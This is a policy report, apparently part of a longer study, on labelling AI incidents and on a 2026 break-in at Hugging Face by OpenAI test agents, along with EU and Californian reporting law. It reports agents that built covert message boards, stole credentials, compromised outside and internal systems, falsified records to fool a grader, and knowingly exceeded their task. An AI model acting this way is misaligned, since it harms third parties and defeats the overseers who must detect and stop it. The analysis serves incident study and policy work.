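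A register could reserve "loss of control" for events that meet a strict test and record the others under plainer headings, with one for agents that missed a stop instruction and another for agents that resisted one. Researchers could still use the other events as warning signs, and emergency planners would have a short list of those that met the test.

### What would overturn the February 2026 judgement?

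In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities include evading oversight, carrying out long plans and preventing people from taking countermeasures, and a system would have to combine them over a long period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

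Some of the evidence behind that judgement is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, but reliably failed at longer ones. Leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues had also seen the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary form, in laboratories. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get past safeguards outside a simulation, but it doesn't overturn the judgement as stated, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

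The main thing missing is evidence that a system can withstand a determined effort to remove it. The judgement would be hard to maintain if an agent kept running for weeks on computers it had obtained, after both its operator and the computers' owner had tried to shut it down. The evidence in February fell well short of this. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

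*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and then into 13 aspects that researchers can measure. Testing these separately could show that a particular model has the skills but not the motive. But Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require a model to use all its skills together against people who are trying to stop it, and separate tests couldn't show that it can do this.

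A lack of proof that AI systems can escape control is not strong evidence that they can't, because researchers may never be able to test this realistically. Uuk and his co-authors reviewed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication, and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They think responsible research may never produce such results for the most dangerous properties. No responsible laboratory, for example, would release a model onto the internet to find out whether anyone could catch it. Models also now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

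Developers could instead try to show that they can regain control. AISI said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Because the strict definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, developers could measure this in drills. They could let an agent work on an isolated network, have staff remove it without warning, and record how long this takes and what else they have to switch off. If removal became slower and more disruptive with each new model, that would be evidence against the February judgement even if no system had ever escaped.

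## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had to remove agents from a network in a real incident. Agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, and about a week later other test agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to describe the intrusion. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. METR, which tests AI models independently of the companies that make them, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because METR studied only the agents' behaviour, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of its decisions.

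### Two months of warning signs

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and attempted unsuccessfully to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file and used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. The agents didn't need to hack the service to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

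By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

The next warning came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

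The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance, even though responders had identified the board on 27 June. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

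### The intrusion

METR estimates that the restarted tests involved tens of thousands of agents or more. Some of them reached the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that evening they had set up new message boards on the rebuilt service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

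Impossible tasks were again part of the problem. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. When agents could not pass honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and some thought Hugging Face might hold useful material.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

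By then the attack had already largely subsided. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and by that morning all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know what it was.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also corrected its first description of how long the attack lasted, to about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half days inside its systems.

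### From criminal to test subject

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model the system ran on or who had launched it. The company supposed the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available model without any. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Everything in the disclosure suggested a criminal using an unusually automated tool, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence on Hugging Face's own computers.

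On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), who reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by then a week had passed since the breach.

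OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. It first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", and a week later said it was a research prototype it had never intended to release. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI added what Hugging Face could not have known. OpenAI's disclosure completely changed the apparent cause of the break-in but not the record of what had happened on Hugging Face's computers.

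Journalists at Axios (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026) and Fortune (2026) soon described the event in their own words, as did Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who gave a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The table also includes the British minister Narayan's September statement, which covered other incidents too. The table's last column gives the closest of the usual labels.

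| Date | Who | Words used | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | "agentic attacker" | Misuse |
| 20 July | Axios | "AI-led operations" | Misuse, by implication |
| 21 July | OpenAI | "an unprecedented cyber incident" | None, as it gives no cause |
| 28 July | Willison | "accidental cyberattack" | Accident |
| 29 July | Fortune | "the first significant autonomous AI hack" | None, as it leaves intent open |
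| 26 August | OpenAI | "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" | Misalignment |
| 26 August | METR | one of several "misalignment incidents" | Misalignment |
| Late August | Cotra | "a major warning shot" | None, as it concerns future risk |
| September | Narayan | "beyond what their operators intended" | Unauthorised action |

Nobody in the table calls the break-in a loss of control, though some news reports called the agents "rogue", a word that others dispute. By late August, the two organisations with the best access to the evidence had both settled on misalignment, which is not one of the three usual labels. OpenAI conceded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

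### What METR could examine

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that this material covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dates from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards in May and the events of 19 July. The investigation also did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR states that, apart from cases it marks, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's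 models. It admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

These limits affect some labels more than others. METR's evidence covers what the agents did and why, which is what an investigator needs to judge misalignment. An investigator also needs to know about the safeguards to judge whether the incident was an accident, and about the response to judge whether it was a loss of control, but the main source on both is the company whose conduct is in question.

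### Did anyone intend harm?

The break-in does not meet the test for misuse. OpenAI asked the agents to attack software, because ExploitGym tests that ability, but each agent had one assigned target, and METR found that the instructions clearly limited the agent to one specified weakness. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that a person wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

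The agents' aim is harder to establish. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Its August report still described an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked.

According to METR, the agents already had a cheat that let them work out the expected answer to any task without solving it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that they developed it within four hours. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they wanted to find out how to fool this check. OpenAI wasn't running one, and as far as METR can tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.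 If so, they didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they were after answers, OpenAI could make the answers harder to reach. That would have done little to stop agents that already had answers and wanted to disguise how they got them. For those agents, it would be better to remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding this kind of behaviour in training.

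METR's evidence on motive is suggestive but fairly rough. Its investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, and most expressed several motives at once. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%, but METR considers the two hard to separate. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for the analysis, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture.

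Misuse is still a good description of the event as Hugging Face experienced it. Someone else's agents had used stolen credentials to enter its systems and copy private data. Its staff had to close the weaknesses, replace the credentials and rebuild machines, whoever was responsible. The wrong label probably did more harm to the search for a culprit than to the cleanup. For five days, anyone relying on the public account would have thought police should look for a criminal, when the operator was a well-known company that didn't yet know it was involved.

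The defences against misuse also worked badly here. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face's staff then switched to an open model they could run themselves. OpenAI had turned off its own misuse filters for the test to measure the most its models could do, so those filters did not restrain the agents.

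### Safeguards switched off and warnings passed over

Turning off the filters was defensible for this kind of test if the test environment could contain the agents. But OpenAI had also loosened or lacked several other protections. The agents ran without the fuller instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial products, and without the second model that can review risky actions. Some could also work on a task for far longer than the agents available to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had focused it on staff use of coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

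OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, its usual product instructions and software could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. This may be less reassuring at this scale, because an even hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

OpenAI reviewed the models' training and found cases where it had rewarded them for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. In one training run for the main model, such probing became more common over time. OpenAI had not intended to teach this, but its training partly caused the agents' behaviour.

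Human decisions also allowed the problem to continue, most importantly the advice on 27 June not to stop the test and the restart on 7 July, two days after responders had found the compromise. OpenAI now accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The staff who let the test run probably saw agents misbehaving in a test designed to provoke hacking, which may have looked much less alarming at the time. Whether the safeguards were adequate is also at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

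"Accident" is a good label for the broken tasks, the shared login, the missing monitoring and the restart. But the word can make deliberate choices sound like bad luck, as it can with the disabled brake in the Uber crash.

It poorly describes what the agents did once they had the opportunity. In METR's transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that hacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

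This evidence helps show whether the agents acted knowingly, which separates misalignment from a mistake in Google DeepMind's scheme. AISI could not answer that question about its own agents that July. METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. An agent can know that an action is forbidden without working out the harm it will do, but the agents that debated whether the attack was ethical had at least considered the harm. The evidence for misalignment is therefore much stronger here than in AISI's case.

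### How long did stopping take?

OpenAI's response time depends on which alert it is measured from. OpenAI received the 19 July alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They had blocked the test completely by 20 July, 23 days after the 27 June alert about the same test.

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was still running at a low level. These later shutdowns extended well beyond the test that had caused the trouble, so they don't show that the agents resisted shutdown for ten days. The version found on 29 July suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it was running.

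Staff could have stopped the agents much earlier. They knew on 27 June which test was responsible, and they could have kept the tests paused in early July. Under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, the event was not a loss of control, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both regained control with effort and expense that were far from extreme.

Control still failed at every stage of the loop that Chin and colleagues describe, which consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention. On 27 June, staff sensed the problem but made the wrong decision. From 8 to 13 July, sensing failed. Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, so nobody was directing or restraining them. On 19 July, sensing worked and the decision was right, but intervention took hours. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An agent solved its assigned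 task three minutes before responders began to shut the runs down.

The intrusion of 19 July also shows why stopping an agent may not be enough. Agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stix and colleagues would count this under persistence, because ending the earlier runs had not undone their work.

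Another worry is that the records staff would use to decide when to step in could be falsified. METR found that agents had deliberately created false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it saw were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the grader, not people. But a more thorough version of the same trick could hide behaviour from a human reviewer.

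The agents' sudden halt on 12 July makes it difficult to judge how serious the loss of control could have become. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut out the remaining agents, but it did not have to do so while all 700 were active. People regained control, but an investigator cannot say how hard that would have been if the coordinators had kept running.

### A different label for each stage

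Nobody intended harm in the break-in, the agents went beyond their instructions, and their operator could still stop them. The usual labels are separated by these three factors, but this combination has no agreed label, and the stages of the event suggest why.

Up to 7 July, the event was mainly an accident in the broad sense, which includes negligence. OpenAI set impossible tasks, gave its agents a shared service and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. These decisions explain how the agents got the opportunity, but not why they took it. From 8 to 13 July, misalignment is the better label, because the agents pursued an aim that OpenAI did not want, by means that many of them recognised as forbidden. Using that label alone, though, would put the blame on the model and leave out the people who had ignored the alert.

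The incident was a loss of control only in a weak and temporary sense, during the days when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and the hours on 19 July before it stopped them. Calling it that highlights the slow detection and response, which the other labels leave out, but the strict sense of the term would exaggerate the agents' ability to resist. The attack looked like misuse to Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI told it of the likely connection, but that label doesn't explain what caused the attack.

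If a register allowed only one label for the incident, "misalignment" would be the most accurate, with the missed warnings listed as a contributing cause and a note that people regained control. Officials who had to choose among misuse, accident and loss of control would have to file the case as an accident. Whether the law required OpenAI to report the event need not depend on any of these labels.

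## Whether EU and state reporting laws covered the break-in

In July 2026, laws in the European Union and California required AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's regulator. California took the view that its law didn't require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's did. Their arguments are about how much harm the break-in did, whether the models were on the market and what kind of test the agents were taking. They have little to do with whether the break-in was an accident or a loss of control.

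Laws that require AI incident reporting are new. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 two months later, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act requires companies to report a *serious incident*. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

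- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Intent makes no difference, so a fraud and an engineering fault both count if they do the same damage. A near miss doesn't count. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this.

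The definition applies to two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. OpenAI wasn't testing a high-risk product in July, so only Article 55 could apply to the break-in.

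Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories, which include OpenAI. The table also includes the American deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
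| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
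| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours |

The Code's five-day category covers a type of event, a security breach. It doesn't match any of the four results in the Act's definition, which are all kinds of damage. The break-in was plainly a breach but may not have caused any of the listed harms.

### Did the break-in do serious harm?

Nobody died or fell ill because of the break-in. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it isn't obviously critical infrastructure. Its staff restored what the agents had damaged, so the disruption wasn't irreversible.

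The other two results are more plausible. If the stolen credentials and code exposed Europeans' personal data, the break-in may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, which could count as harm to property, though the Act doesn't define how much harm is "serious". Given these facts, a cautious company would probably report the break-in, but a company could reasonably argue that it didn't have to.

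### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

The bigger dispute is whether the Act applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the European think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in likely falls outside the reporting duty because the main model was unreleased, the test was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

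Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, holds the same view more firmly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Scannell as telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thinks that a company does not put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The European Commission's public guide to the Act supports this side of the argument, describing research and development before release as "not subject to this regulation".

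A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously read the Act differently. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in Hugging Face's case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

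The comparison makes sense as policy, because laboratories are exempt on the grounds that their experiments stay inside, and OpenAI's didn't. But Article 2(8) has no exception for experiments that escape. The closest provision withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The break-in doesn't seem to fit that definition, because OpenAI had intended to keep its agents off the internet.

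There is a better argument for coverage based on the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the attacking agents and was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts tests done before a model reaches the market, so its wording doesn't exempt tests of Sol. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage, but the words "directly or indirectly" weaken that reply because agents on both models shared what they found.

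This argument works only because OpenAI happened to include a released model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If a developer tested only unreleased models, an identical attack would be reportable only under the Commission's broader reading. That would be odd, because unreleased models are often a company's most capable. Küsters calls the gap structural for this reason, and notes that aviation handles it better because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

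Even if the duty applied in July, the AI Office could not yet punish a company for ignoring it. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 uses the term *critical safety incident*. The text of the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill before it passed list four kinds:

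1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth also requires that the deception take place "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

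The first three are easy to rule out. The agents took Hugging Face's code, not a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. The damage also came nowhere near the law's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk. The break-in does fit another part of the law's description of that risk, which covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53's third category covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the law doesn't specify how much control people must lose. If an agent evaded its developer for a month but hurt nobody, the category wouldn't apply. The debate over strict and loose definitions of loss of control therefore doesn't affect whether California gets a report about the break-in.

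That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions in July and found each of them uncertain:

- **Deceiving the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
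- **Outside a test for deception.** This condition is arguably met, because ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
- **Greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that the break-in, with limited financial damage and no injuries, was a long way from mass casualties.

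In August, METR found that agents had falsified records to fool the automatic grader. This strengthens the case that the first condition was met, since the grader is arguably part of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR saw only small, obvious examples.

The deception category might fit the 19 July intrusion better, because the target was the developer. But reading the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool isn't deception in itself, and anyone who wanted a report would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

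Developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them to study how models deceive. The exclusion for tests avoids discouraging this research by making every such result reportable. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so OpenAI wasn't exempt merely because the agents were taking a test.

California decided that the break-in fell short of the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the decision to settle for a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers might therefore have had much the same argument under that bill.

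New York's and Illinois's laws wouldn't have covered the break-in either. Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, but that doesn't help when the event isn't reportable. When the governor signed New York's law, it was also not due to take effect until January 2027, so it probably couldn't have bound OpenAI in July.

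A report under these laws might not have revealed much. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. METR and OpenAI later voluntarily answered some of those questions.

### The reports OpenAI did and didn't file

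OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but that doesn't settle whether it had to. A company can sensibly report an event while doubting that the law requires it. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's reporting template for these models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Two other cases show how narrowly OpenAI may read the duty. The first concerns RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit a flaw.

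A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a breach of EU rules, which the known facts don't establish. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody suffered serious harm, and the definition of a serious incident doesn't cover failed attempts. If the researchers are right, the event was a near miss that a regulator would want to hear about, but it still may not have been a serious incident.

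In the second case, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment. Reuters had already established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything publicly.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that one had arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both outlets seem to draw on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI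 filed it "without undue delay".

The rules barely cover events like the wiki incident. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable damage. The Next Web points out that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without triggering any of the Code's reporting deadlines, because those start only after a breach or a serious harm. Yet agents that were supposed to be working separately had used somebody's website as a meeting place for two months. If officials had learned of that in the spring, they might have looked at OpenAI's tests more closely before July.

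On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. OpenAI set the reporting threshold itself, so the framework is a voluntary commitment and doesn't change what the law requires.

### The Commission's inquiry

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models but did not name them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The questions concerned general safety practices, so the Office could ask them without first deciding whether any particular event was a serious incident.

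On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

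Anthropic's case raises the same legal problem as OpenAI's, because it too happened during testing. It also shows why the AI Office might not want to rely on the reporting duty alone. A company has to report an incident only if it meets the definition, but it must answer a formal request for information either way.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices since. Four months after the break-in, the regulator still had to ask the companies for a count. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

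Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, and that these could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It could eventually require corrective measures, restrict or recall a model, or fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

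People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so such a case might not concern late reporting. The companies would then have to explain why they hadn't foreseen the escapes, which is closer to the cause than whether they reported on time. The research exemption would still be an obstacle, and lawyers have doubted this reading too.

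### OpenAI's proposal for California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI defines such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

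The word "could" would cover some near misses, a real change from a law that mostly applies only after someone is injured. But the definition covers little beyond the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company. The table compares it with the existing rules. Apart from California's position on the Hugging Face break-in, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

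| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? | Covered by OpenAI's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Arguable | No, according to the state | Yes |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Probably not, without serious harm | Arguable, as deception | No, there was no third party |
| Anthropic model's access to three organisations | Arguable | Probably not | Yes, if confidential information was at risk |
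| RubyGems | Not on the known facts | No | Only if the agents tried to exploit the flaw |
| German wiki | Not on the known facts | No | Probably not |

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left very little time for a new bill. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank on implementing SB 53, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

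### Harm or behaviour as the trigger

Most of these rules apply when someone is hurt or loses something. A law can instead apply because of what a system did, whether or not any damage followed, as California's fourth category does.

There are good reasons to require reports only after harm occurs. An injury or a destroyed database is comparatively easy to establish, and a company can decide whether to file without working out its model's goal. A small state office can read all the reports because there are fewer of them. Developers also have less reason to avoid difficult tests, since they don't have to report harmless misbehavior in the laboratory.

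The reports arrive late and depend on luck. Arnold and Llerena remark that if a law covers only mass casualties or enormous damage, officials learn nothing from the reports that they wouldn't already know. Harm also depends on how careful the victim is. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but a less careful company might have lost far more to the same agents.

Behaviour can give warning before anyone gets hurt, but it is much harder to write into a law. If a law requires reports of "deceptive techniques", for example, a developer may need weeks of investigation to decide whether an agent hid something on purpose, yet the report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let deception or loss of control trigger a report without requiring either. They suggest that unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as cybersecurity, and security failures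 should also trigger one.

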